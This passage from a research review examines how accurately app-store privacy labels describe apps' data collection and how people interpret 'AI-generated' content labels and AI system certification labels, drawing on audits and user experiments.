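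The scoring favors short labels, because participants also earned credit for every option they correctly left blank. On a list of 14 kinds of data, someone who selected nothing would score 86% for an app that collected only two. The correct answers also depended on which text participants had read, so those whose text disclosed more had more to find. The label had no advantage on purposes, where 26% of participants reached the researchers' threshold of 88% after reading the Data Safety section, compared with 35% after reading the policy. This fits what Lin and colleagues observed, since readers must tap to see the purposes.

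In the same study, 53% of participants agreed that they had often checked the Data Safety section before installing an app. The study took place in early 2024, and awareness had probably grown by then. But people also tend to overstate how much they read, as participants did in Hoy's study of an allergy medicine advertisement.

Labels may address only about half of people's privacy questions, as the grid label's designers noted, so even readers who understand every term may not find what they want to know. Participants in the 2022 iPhone interviews wanted to know how long companies keep data, which companies receive it and what might happen to them as a result. Neither label has an entry for any of these.

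### How people read a missing entry

About half of the participants in Zhang, Feng and colleagues' study assumed that a label covers all the data an app collects. Anyone who assumes this will wrongly conclude that an app doesn't collect whatever its label omits, even when the developer has followed Apple's rules. The other half were unsure or doubted that the labels were complete, and some of them suspected that companies disclosed only what they had to.

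Lin and colleagues used Google Maps to test whether iPhone users understood what a missing heading meant. At the time, Apple's label for the app had only the heading "Data Linked to You", which meant that Google had declared no tracking and no collection of data not linked to users. Yet ten of the 12 participants believed that Google Maps tracked them, and five believed that it collected data not linked to them. One said she would have liked a clear statement that the app collected nothing else.

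Participants may have thought of location when the interviewer asked whether a map app tracked them. The interview script reduced this problem by having the interviewer explain Apple's definition of tracking to anyone who misunderstood it, then ask again. Google's reputation more likely explains their answers. On Android, where the label for the same app explicitly stated that it shared no data with third parties, three of the 12 participants were surprised and believed it shared data anyway.

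People seem to interpret a missing entry according to what they already believe about the company. Trusting readers take it to mean "no", and suspicious ones take it to mean that the company is hiding something. Google's explicit statement was clear to most of the 12 Android users, eight of whom explained it correctly and three partly. The grid label's grey cells for uncollected data worked for a similar reason. But an explicit "no" is a stronger claim than a missing entry, and it does more harm if the developer filled in the form wrongly.

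### How often the labels are wrong

Researchers have checked labels against apps' privacy policies, their code and the data the apps send while running. Checking the data sent is the most direct test, because Apple counts data as collected only if it leaves the phone.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, tested the accuracy of privacy labels on 5,102 iPhone apps. A program tapped and swiped through each app for three minutes on an iPhone without Apple's usual restrictions, while other software recorded what data the app read and what it sent over the internet. The researchers used a statistical model, trained on hand-sorted traffic, to infer the purpose of each transmission. They then compared the data and purposes with each app's label.

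The audit found at least one error in the labels of 3,423 apps, or 67%. In 3,281 apps, the label left out data that the app sent. In 1,628, it gave the wrong purpose for the data, and in 677 it gave only some of the purposes (an app could have more than one kind of error). Developers most often left out technical details such as screen size and operating system version, which look harmless individually but can together identify a phone. They also often left out user and device identifiers and location.

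The 67% is probably too low for the apps tested and too high for the App Store as a whole. When four students explored 81 of the apps by hand, they found 122 errors, while the program reported only 75, of which 89% were real. The program could not get past many login screens, and three minutes isn't long enough to reach every part of an app. However, the researchers concentrated on apps that used the phone's sensitive data or whose labels conflicted with their privacy policies, and these are more likely than most to have faulty labels.

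In the largest audit, *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues (2023) collected the Google Play pages of 1.1 million Android apps with at least 1,000 downloads. In May 2023, ten months after Google's deadline for labels, only 46.8% of these apps had one. The team then searched the code of the 15,000 most popular apps that declared no data sharing and found that 42% contained at least one advertising or analytics library.

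Lin and colleagues summarise several other audits by teams led by Simon Koch, Konrad Kollnig and Akshath Jain, and by the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser.

| Audit | Labels compared with | Apps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Data sent by the running app | 5,102 iPhone apps | 67% had an error |
| Koch and colleagues | Data sent by the running app | 1,687 iPhone apps | 16% sent undeclared data |
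| Kollnig and colleagues | Advertising libraries in the code | iPhone apps declaring no tracking | 80% contained one |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Advertising and analytics libraries in the code | 15,000 Android apps declaring no sharing | 42% contained one |
| Jain and colleagues | The privacy policy | About 105,000 iPhone apps | 88% had a possible conflict |
| Mozilla Foundation | The privacy policy | 40 popular Android apps | Almost 80% had a conflict |

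The 16% and 67% figures for iPhone apps differ partly because the researchers counted different things. In *Communications of the ACM* in 2022, Cranor describes the 16% as a minimum, based on traffic to known advertising and tracking companies. Xiao and colleagues counted data sent to any destination except Apple, as well as labels that gave the wrong purpose for using data, and they tested a less typical set of apps. Together, the studies suggest that at least 16% of iPhone apps had seriously incomplete labels, and that the true share was probably much higher.

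The other methods are less conclusive. An app can contain an advertising library without using it. Google's exception for companies that work on a developer's behalf may also cover some analytics libraries, so some of Khandelwal and colleagues' 42% could have had correct labels. Comparing a label with a privacy policy misses cases where both are wrong. In 2,346 of the apps that Xiao and colleagues tested, the label and the policy agreed but both left out data that the app sent. A conflict between the two may arise because a single policy often covers a company's website and several apps.

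More recently, Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues (2024) ran Android apps for *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* and also found that the apps' behaviour did not match their labels. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) examined the code of 20 popular apps, and none had declared its data collection correctly. That study did not run the code, so it may have counted some data that never left the phone, which Google doesn't require developers to list.

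Developers also declare too much, but audits measure this less well than undeclared collection, because no short test can prove that an app never collects something its label lists. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore looked for implausible labels. More than 3,500 apps, under 1% of those with labels, listed at least six of the seven possible purposes for every kind of data they collected. Workplace from Meta, an office communication app, listed the same six for everything from text messages to music files. Another sign of over-declaration is that 11.5% of apps declared collecting or sharing precise location without having requested permission to read it.

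The researchers also emailed developers. Of those who replied that they didn't collect data, 41% had labels that declared collection. In some of these cases the reply was probably wrong rather than the label, because many developers think only of the data they receive themselves and forget what their libraries send to others.

Between June 2022 and May 2023, about 45,000 Android apps changed their privacy labels from declaring no data collection to declaring some, and about 44,000 made the opposite change. Some developers had added or removed advertising, and others were correcting mistakes. Khandelwal and colleagues could not determine which reason applied to each of so many apps, and neither could someone comparing an app's old and new labels.

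### Why developers fill them in wrongly

Xiao and colleagues found 347 apps that used data for advertising but gave its purpose as "App Functionality" on their labels. They suspect that some developers deliberately chose a more acceptable reason. Network traffic can't show a developer's motive, however, and there is good evidence that developers who try to be accurate also make mistakes.

Cranor and her colleagues watched 12 iPhone developers think aloud as they created labels for their own apps. Many listed too little under "Data Linked to You" because they did not realise that anonymous-looking data becomes linked when a company stores it alongside a person's account. Many also left out data collected by their libraries because they didn't know what the libraries collected. The labels' terms, especially "tracking", confused developers much as they confused users.

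Even careful developers may fill in Apple's form incorrectly if they follow a library maker's guide. Xiao and colleagues examined 18 of these guides and found that nine were incorrect, four were incomplete and one was too vague to use. For example, the analytics library Flurry collected precise location from 76 of the apps that the researchers tested, but its guide did not tell developers to declare location.

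Google's form has similar problems. Khedkar, Schlichtig and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure*, surveyed 41 Android developers and found that 39% sorted their app's data into Google's categories by hand and 37% didn't sort it at all. Several in the second group said their apps collected nothing, so they may have had nothing to sort, but others may have guessed. Developers were generally confident that they knew what data their apps collected, but less confident about matching it to Google's categories. One company told Khandelwal and colleagues by email that its administrator had not understood the word "ephemerally", which Google uses for data held only briefly. As a result, the label left out data the company had meant to declare.

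The way the stores check labels gives developers little reason to be exact. Apple tells users on the label that it has not verified the information, although most participants in the 2022 iPhone interviews believed that it had. Google reviews the form before it publishes an app, and it has warned developers when it detected undeclared data leaving the phone. But some developers told Khandelwal and colleagues that Google rejected a form several times and then accepted the same answers. Others had concluded that Google looks only for data missing from the form, never for data listed unnecessarily. One declared everything, including phone numbers the app didn't collect, because this seemed safest. Another said they had declared collection that did not take place because Google would not otherwise publish the app. Only Google could confirm whether it was wrong or had detected a library the developer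 had overlooked.

### Accurate labels that mislead

An audit can find developers' errors in labels, but it will pass a label that is correct under the store's definitions and still misleads people. For example, Apple's label for Google Maps listed third-party advertising as one purpose of the data but had no "Data Used to Track You" heading. The label can still be accurate because Apple's definition of tracking excludes advertising based on data that the company gathered itself. Someone who thinks "tracking" covers all advertising based on personal data would take the missing heading to mean that Google Maps did no such advertising.

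Google's weather app is another example. Its developer can truthfully declare that the app doesn't collect location, although most people would say an app has collected their location if it sends it to a server. Khandelwal and colleagues could compare millions of such declarations without finding this problem, because it comes from the definition of "collect". Interviews can reveal it, but an interviewer who sees only the label can't tell whether the developer filled it in correctly.

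Interview participants sometimes can't tell whether a confusing label entry is a mistake. Chipotle's label listed names, email addresses and phone numbers under "Data Not Linked to You", which Zhang, Feng and colleagues think may have been the developer's error. One participant concluded that the company was lying, and others tried to work out a meaning of "linked" that would make the entry true. People can therefore learn the wrong meaning of a term from an incorrect entry, and may apply it to correct labels.

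The two problems need different remedies. Cranor recommends that app development tools automatically list the data an app collects, and that the stores check as much of each label as they can by machine and spot-check the rest. This would catch many undeclared transmissions but would not clarify what "tracking" means. For that, Cranor wants the companies to agree on terms that match ordinary usage and to test them on developers and users. An app can now have different labels in the two stores, and both may be correct. At the time of the interviews, Tumblr's Android label listed no data shared with third parties, while its iPhone label listed four kinds of data used for tracking. Lin and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from the definitions or from a mistake. They report that *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023), which compared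 165,000 apps available in both stores, found inconsistencies between the labels of most apps that had both.

If the stores verified labels before fixing the unclear terms in them, misleading entries could become more persuasive. Eleven of the 12 Android users Lin and colleagues interviewed found it helpful that Google Maps had passed an "independent security review", although some weren't sure who had carried it out. A similar mark beside "no data collected" would probably reassure people too, including those who don't know about the exceptions.

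## Experiments on labels for AI-generated content

An app's privacy label can be accurate and still mislead people who understand its terms differently from the app store. People can misread AI-content labels in a similar way. An "AI-generated" label on a news picture describes how the picture was made, but many people read it as a judgment of whether the story is true. These are separate questions, since a newspaper can illustrate a true report with an AI image, and anyone can attach a real photograph of one flood to a false claim about another.

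*Labeling AI-Generated Content*, a policy paper by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), separates two aims of labelling. Process labels, such as "AI-generated", tell viewers how someone created or edited an item. Harm labels, such as "misleading", aim to make an item less likely to deceive viewers, whatever tools its maker used. Large platforms mostly use process labels. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reviewed the labels of ten platforms, including "AI Info" on Meta's sites and "Created using AI tools" on the art-sharing site DeviantArt. The EU's icons also concern only where content came from. But much of the public demand for labels comes from fear of deception, so people tend to expect process labels to protect them from it.

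### What people think the words mean

Ziv Epstein, David Rand and colleagues tested which labels people associate with which kinds of content. According to MIT Sloan, participants linked "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" most closely with content made using AI. They linked "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) add in *Labeling Synthetic Content* that "AI-generated" did poorly in those tests as a label for misleading content, while "manipulated" and "not real" were the most consistent choices. Platforms therefore need different words to warn about deception than to explain how an image was made.

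Readers can overestimate how much AI contributed to content labeled "AI-generated". Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. They asked some participants, without giving them a definition, what the label means on a headline. On a seven-point scale, participants agreed most that AI had written the whole article (5.11), and less that it had checked the facts (3.63) or chosen the topic (3.29). A news site that used AI only to shorten a headline could truthfully add the label and leave many readers believing that no journalist had written the story.

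Gamage and colleagues created ten labels that differed in tone, icon, position and amount of detail, and randomly assigned 911 people to see one of them or none. Everyone judged the same eight images, four of them real and four made or edited with AI, including deepfakes. All ten labels made people more likely to think that the images came from AI. A plain "Made with AI" in the bottom corner had the strongest effect, with an average rating of 3.5 out of 5, and the same words with a diamond icon were nearly as effective. Labels with the word "Deepfake" were less effective, and some participants weren't sure that the word referred to AI.

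However, the researchers also labeled the real photographs, which made up half of the images, so much of the increase in belief that images were AI-generated was mistaken. One participant began to wonder whether photos that had seemed real were made by AI. The test therefore measured how well a label persuades people, which is useful to know only if platforms label the right images.

### Labels on misleading images

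*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, run in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans, on how labels affect belief in false stories. Each person saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as both AI-generated and misleading. Some posts had no label, and others had one of several process or harm labels. Participants first reported how likely they were to share the post or interact with it in other ways. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed its claim.

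Every label lowered belief. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. In the second experiment, a label that disclosed the use of AI and warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief the most, by 0.34.

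People believed a claim less when they saw the "AI-Generated" label, even though the label didn't address whether the claim was true. On average, they also reported that every label helped them at least somewhat to understand whether the content was true. Because every image was misleading, any fall in belief counted as an improvement, and a label that made people distrust everything would have scored well. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether people had good reasons for believing these posts less.

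Altay and Gilardi found that the label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate and people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or AI had written them. The label's effect was three times smaller than that of a "False" label, according to The Swiss Times' *People distrust AI-generated headlines*.

Labels seem to change beliefs more than behaviour on social media. In both of Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the label "AI-Generated" made no significant difference to whether people said they would share, like or comment on a post. Gamage and colleagues found no effect on these intentions either, but their test could hardly have detected one because people had little wish to engage with the images even without labels. With or without labels, the average likelihood was about 1.7 out of 5 for liking, 1.5 for commenting and a little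 over 2 for sharing.

Labels may also matter less for arguments than for apparent evidence. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, reports that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and that the labels made no difference although most participants believed them. This makes sense because readers can judge an argument's reasons without knowing who wrote them, whereas a photograph supports a claim only if the event in it took place, so learning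 that AI made it removes the support.

### True and false claims with real and AI-made images

To test whether labels improve people's judgment or only make them believe less, researchers need true and false claims, each shown with both real and AI-made images. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, ran such an experiment in April 2025 with 1,354 people, about half from the United States and half from the EU. They first held five focus groups with 18 people in total, many of whom liked the idea of labels and thought labels would help expose misinformation.

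All participants judged whether the main claim was true in each of the same 24 posts, six for each combination of true or false claim and real or AI-generated image. A control group saw no labels. A labelling group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image and on no others. In a mislabelling group, a third of the images were wrongly marked, so some AI images had no label and some real photographs had one.

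The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the control group.

| Image | Claim | Example of a claim | Correct judgements when labels were present |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | False | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham, England | More |
| AI-made | True | Lady Gaga will appear in the second season of *Wednesday* | Fewer |
| Real | False | People have seen a previously unknown species in Chernobyl | Fewer |
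| Real | True | Someone tried to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington | No clear difference |

Labels slightly improved people's judgment of the posts that lawmakers worry about most, which are false claims with AI images. People correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. Labels also made people less willing to believe true claims with AI images and more willing to believe false claims with real photographs.

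Before collecting data, the researchers considered three possible effects of labels. Labels might make people think harder about every post, make them think harder only about labelled posts, or lead them to take a label as a sign of falsehood and its absence as a sign of truth. Only the last fits the mixture of gains and losses. Labels didn't affect how confident people were in their answers, so people were just as sure of the new mistakes.

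The mislabelling group also believed claims with AI images more often than the labelling group did, whether the claims were true or false, because some of those images had no label. Someone who spreads a fake image and avoids the label would therefore gain credibility from the labelling system. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they believed claims with real photographs, but each person saw only four wrongly labelled photographs, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

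The instructions may have strengthened the effect. The researchers described the task as identifying posts with false claims and told the two labelled groups that the platform marked images that might be AI-made. People looking for falsehoods will naturally treat such a mark as a clue. The researchers also couldn't find enough real posts that paired true claims with AI images, so they created some by rewriting the captions of false posts to make them true. But people scrolling through a feed spend only a few seconds on each post and may depend on such clues even more.

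### Separating judgement from caution

Accuracy on false claims alone is a poor measure of judgement, because someone who rejects every post gets all the false claims right without distinguishing them from true ones. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study decisions under uncertainty. It provides separate measures of the ability to tell true claims from false ones and the general tendency to accept or reject claims.

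The theory assumes that each claim gives a reader an impression of how believable it is. True claims seem more believable than false ones on average, but the impressions overlap, and those for each kind of claim follow a bell curve of the same width. The reader accepts a claim if the impression is above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. If it is zero, the reader can't tell true claims from false ones. Bias, written c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the two centres. A positive bias means the reader tends to reject claims.

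Researchers calculate both from the share of true claims a person accepts (H) and the share of false claims the person accepts (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, and a share of 16% becomes about −1. Suppose someone accepts 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones, which convert to −0.23 and −0.71. Subtracting the second from the first gives a sensitivity of about 0.48, and reversing the sign of their average gives a bias of 0.47. This person can partly tell true claims from false ones but rejects most of both.

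Sensitivity averaged 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the groups that saw labels. Bias averaged 0.47 across all three groups. At that bias, the lower sensitivity means accepting about 40% of true claims instead of 41%, and 25% of false claims instead of 24%. Labels therefore led to roughly one more mistake per hundred claims of each kind.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that this fall in sensitivity had an effect size of 0.05, far below the 0.2 that counts as small, and a p-value of .046. If labels had no effect on sensitivity, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 4.6% of the time. This is weak evidence that labels make people worse judges overall. The evidence that people treat labels as a sign of truth or falsehood is much stronger, since the pattern across the different kinds of post was highly significant.

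The overall effect of labels also depends on the mix of posts. The experiment had equal numbers of all four kinds, unlike a real feed. If most AI images in a feed accompanied false claims and real photographs rarely did, labels would help on balance. They would do harm in a feed full of real photographs with false captions, a form of misinformation that was common before AI images and still is.

*Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026), an article from Höltervennhoff's research centre, quotes her as suggesting that labels make people more cautious but not more accurate. However, the measure of bias didn't differ significantly between the groups with and without labels, so it doesn't support the claim that labels make people more cautious about posts in general. It seems more likely that people became more suspicious of labelled posts and less suspicious of unlabelled ones.

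### The implied truth effect

When some items in a feed have a warning, people may conclude that somebody checked the others and found nothing wrong. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues named this the implied truth effect in 2020, after experiments with fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines. In their first experiment, warnings lowered belief in the marked headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in unmarked headlines by 0.011.

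Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether AI labels do the same for pictures. In April 2025, 877 Instagram users in Germany each saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six with real news photographs and six with images made or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images had a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really taken place.

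The two labels lowered these ratings by almost the same amount, about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. Ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth of the direct effect. This small gain can add up because unlabelled images are so numerous. On these figures, if people saw about five unlabelled fakes for each labelled one, the labels would produce no net drop in belief in fakes.

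This calculation probably overstates the harm, because the rise was clearest for real photographs (0.024) and was smaller and not significant for unlabelled AI images (0.011). Believing that a real photograph shows a real event is correct, so much of the implied truth effect in this study was an improvement. The study had too few participants to establish whether the rise differed between the two kinds of image. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested the more dangerous case, in which a real photograph accompanies a false claim, and found that the extra trust misled people. Altay and Gilardi found no implied truth effect for unlabelled headlines, perhaps because people don't treat headlines as evidence the way they do pictures.

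The effect matters because labelling on social media is far from complete. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with AI tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms had promised to label such content, but they did so inconsistently, and even LinkedIn and Pinterest, which did best, missed some posts. Many AI tools write information about an image's origin into the file, but Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that taking a screenshot removes it.

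People can't easily tell whether labelling is complete. In the labelling group, where every AI image had a label and no real one did, 67.3% of participants said they had noticed AI images without labels, and 48.9% thought some real images had been wrongly labelled. The wording of the questions may have prompted some of these answers. Still, most people would apparently doubt a platform's labelling even if it were entirely correct.

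Labeling genuine content as well could reduce the implied truth effect. When Pennycook and colleagues put a "Verified" label on some true headlines, the effect on unlabeled headlines disappeared. YouTube now shows "Captured with a camera" in a video's description if the file's origin data confirms it. The label helps only people whose cameras record such data, and viewers might start to doubt genuine footage from older phones.

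### How much detail to give

The simplest response when readers overestimate AI's role in a news story is to tell them exactly what it did. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* with 34 people, who read short news articles that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. A one-line disclosure stated only that an AI tool had largely generated the article or had helped edit it. A detailed one listed the tasks AI had performed, added that a human had reviewed the article, and gave an email address for reporting errors. All participants first read four articles without a disclosure. About half then read eight with one-line disclosures, and the others read eight with detailed ones.

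Neither the one-line nor the detailed disclosure changed trust in political articles. Average trust in lifestyle articles was 9.9 out of 15 with no disclosure, 10.2 with the one-line version and 9.2 with the detailed one. Half of the participants would have subscribed to the outlet after reading articles without a disclosure, compared with 44% after the one-line disclosures and 28% after the detailed ones. The fall was statistically significant only when the detailed disclosure described heavy use of AI. Yet 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed version, mostly because it was more transparent.

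Lower trust may have been a reasonable response to what the detailed version revealed. For lightly edited articles, the one-line version mentioned only "an extra layer to the editing process", whereas the detailed one mentioned help with structure, language and suggestions for fact-checking. Readers of the detailed version learned about more of the AI's work, so the study can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the additional facts. A news organisation might prefer the one-line version because it keeps subscribers, but its readers would know less about how AI was used.

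Participants also used more tokens to see an article's source when there was a disclosure, believing that their supply was limited. This may not mean that disclosures encouraged careful reading, since in interviews more people gave interest in the topic as a reason (22) than trust (19). Everyone had also read the articles without disclosures first, so they may have used more tokens later because the session was nearing its end. Eight participants said they had used one because it was the last article. The results are tentative because the study had 34 participants, most of them aged 25 to 34 and recruited around a research institute.

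The researchers excluded six of the original 40 laboratory participants (15%) because they hadn't noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session, despite instructions to read it. Several of the others compared the long version of the disclosure to cookie notices, which they accept without reading.

Other studies of label detail have not found the same loss of trust. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that more detailed labels on AI images seemed more transparent to people but didn't affect engagement, which depended more on how much was at stake in the content. Among Gamage and colleagues' ten designs, people gave the highest trust rating to one that listed how an image was made, like a nutrition label. But that design was one of the weaker ones at making people think AI was involved. Some participants found it too long, and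 others couldn't tell which part of the image came from AI.

Many of Prajod and colleagues' participants suggested a short label with details behind a link or icon as a compromise. Meta has moved in this direction. After people complained that it had falsely flagged their images, it replaced "Made with AI" with "AI Info", which links to more information. The new label is less likely to be wrong about an edited photograph, but it tells people less unless they follow the link, and Svirsky's experiments on hidden privacy settings suggest that many won't.

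### The case for labelling anyway

No published experiment appears to have randomly added AI labels to posts on a working social network and recorded what people did. The closest evidence is about misinformation warnings. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a Twitter study by Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman, which found that warning labels had no overall effect on how people interacted with posts, although warnings that explained the problem well could reduce interaction. Labels on real posts also compete for attention with everything else on the screen, and some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants missed the label at first even though they saw only one post.

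Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, argue that such labels give no information about truth, stigmatise legitimate uses of AI and encourage misplaced trust in unmarked content. The experiments support all three points to some degree. Germani and Spitale instead propose asking people to explain how they used AI, and teaching the public to judge information. But such explanations resemble the detailed disclosures that Prajod and colleagues tested, which reduced subscriptions to the outlet and which some readers skipped. They also depend on creators' honesty, and those who want to deceive have no reason to cooperate.

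The better argument for labels is that people can have good reasons to know how something was made even when it deceives nobody. Members of the focus groups wanted to recognise the work of human artists, and thought that labels could correct unrealistic expectations of what life looks like. Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, concludes on philosophical grounds that public platforms should enforce a duty to label AI-made content. Labels that name AI serve this purpose, since participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments rated them the most helpful for understanding how an image was made. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 75.7% of the people who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms and 13.5% didn't. This preference is relevant to what platforms owe people, though it is poor evidence that labels protect them.

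The measured harm is also small, and platforms may be able to reduce it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend telling users plainly that the label concerns an image's origin and not the truth of a post, though nobody has shown that this stops people from confusing the two. Platforms that want to fight misinformation also need other tools, such as fact-checking and removing false posts. Changing the label to "Misleading" is not enough by itself, because it did no better than "AI-generated" in Germany and a platform can use it honestly only after someone has checked the content.

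These experiments on images took place between October 2023 and April 2025, when many participants had seen few AI labels and few true stories with AI pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suspect that a general dislike of AI explains part of the labels' effect, and that a similar study might have different results in a few years. If AI images become common in reliable news, people will have less reason to take the label as a sign of falsehood. They would then doubt fewer true stories, but the label would also lose much of its small effect on belief in false ones.

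## User studies of labels for AI systems and automated decisions

An AI-content label applies to one picture or article, while a label for an AI system has to describe software that produces many different outputs, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Researchers, companies and governments have devised several kinds of system label for different readers.

| Form | Intended reader | Usual content |
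|---|---|---|
| Model card | Engineers and auditors | A model's uses, performance, biases and limitations |
| AI nutrition label | Customers | Type of model, use and storage of data, human oversight |
| Certification mark | Customers | A seal showing that an auditor checked the system against a list of criteria |
| AI energy label | People choosing between models | A grade for energy use |
| Algorithm register | The public | A public body's list of the algorithms it uses and their purposes |
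| Notice of an automated decision | The person affected | The fact that software made the decision and, under the GDPR, the logic and likely consequences |

Model cards suit people who build software. In Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues' *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one interviewee called the standard card "fantastic for an engineer" but wasn't sure what the engineer's client would need. Another doubted that people at work would read it all in advance. Developers also leave parts of the cards blank. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of the cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, that found developers often filled in the training details but neglected evaluations and environmental impact.

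The other forms are for people without that training. "AI Nutrition Facts" copies the layout of a food label, and the Open Ethics Label borrows from energy labels to show where a system's data came from and what kind of algorithm it uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened algorithm registers in 2020. A notice of an automated decision goes to one person at a specific time, for example in a letter refusing a loan.

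### Certification marks and trust

A certification mark demands the least of its readers, because an auditor has already examined the system for them. The Digital Trust Label, from the non-profit Swiss Digital Initiative, condenses 35 criteria into four headings:

- Security, which includes encrypting data in transit.
- Data protection, which includes taking responsibility for managing the data properly.
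- Reliability, which includes keeping the service running.
- Fair user interaction, which includes treating all users equally and not setting prices according to their data.

Outside auditors check a service against the criteria and a committee reviews their report. The label then lasts three years, with two further audits in that time.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people about this label and then surveyed 302 others, who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each survey participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated how much they would trust each AI and how willing they would be to use it, from 0 to 100. They then learned about the label and rated the same two systems again, this time assuming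 both had earned it.

| Average rating | Before | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 |

All four increases were statistically significant, but the design probably inflated them. Nobody rated the systems twice without a label, so the label's effect can't be separated from the effect of being asked again. Between the two ratings, the researchers also asked people whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, which hints at the expected answer. Earlier results are mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, a 2025 paper on automated investment advice, cites a study that found no effect of AI certification labels.

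The survey can't show whether the extra trust was deserved, because the systems existed only as short descriptions, with no record of good or bad decisions. Testing whether labels help people judge systems would require at least two systems, one worse than the other in a way the label revealed, and a measure of whether people trusted the better one more.

The label may have raised trust more than it justified. None of its four headings measures how often an AI's answers are right. Encryption protects a patient's records but doesn't affect the diagnosis, yet trust in the high-stakes systems rose by nine points. This resembles the "health halo" of food labels. Some interviewees warned that a label without accuracy figures could encourage "blind trust".

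The researchers also used the interviews for a limited test of the label's vocabulary, comparing what people expected each heading to cover with its actual definition. The definition matched expectations for 11 of the 12 interviewees on security, nine on data protection, eight on reliability, and only two on "fair user interaction". People who see that last heading on a real product might therefore think it covers things the auditors never checked.

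In a submission on the EU's code for AI-generated content, Miotto and Helberger cite the trust result in support of "quality labels", which would tell people what safeguards a publisher has in place and so help them make an informed assessment. The cited study found higher trust, which is not the same as an informed assessment. Miotto and Helberger also say that any label needs testing with users first.

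### Labels with more than one level

A seal that is either present or absent doesn't show whether a product without one failed its audit or never had one. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) instead tested a traffic-light label, in which green, yellow and red showed how far a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. The 100 participants, all living in Germany or Austria, rated fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a label and some without.

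Participants trusted and accepted products with green labels more than those with red ones, and were more inclined to use them. They also said they would pay more for a product labelled at a higher level. Advertising slogans made no difference to trust. Participants who rated their own AI skills higher trusted green products more and red ones less than others did.

People rated unlabeled products about the same as those with a yellow label, much as some buyers in the smart speaker study by Emami-Naeini and colleagues gave a device without information the benefit of the doubt. A voluntary scheme would therefore mostly attract makers whose products would earn a green label.

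Pfeuffer assigned the colours to products at random and deliberately gave participants no thresholds for them. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of colour, but it means that people trusted a fridge more when it was labelled green even though the colour was arbitrary. The experiment shows that a traffic-light label can raise or lower trust. Whether it moves trust in the right direction would depend entirely on whoever sets the colours, and Pfeuffer thinks objective criteria for setting them don't yet exist.

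### A one-page card against a full report

Bogucka and colleagues came closer to testing whether people can use what a label contains. Their Impact Assessment Card is a single page about one use of an AI system, which they designed with three focus groups. Its fields are:

- The system's name, purpose and operator, and the people it affects.
- Its risk level under the EU's AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable.
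- Its benefits and who enjoys them.
- Its risks, what the operator does about each, and who remains exposed.
- The data it collects, marked as essential or not and as personal or not, and the models that use the data, with their accuracy.
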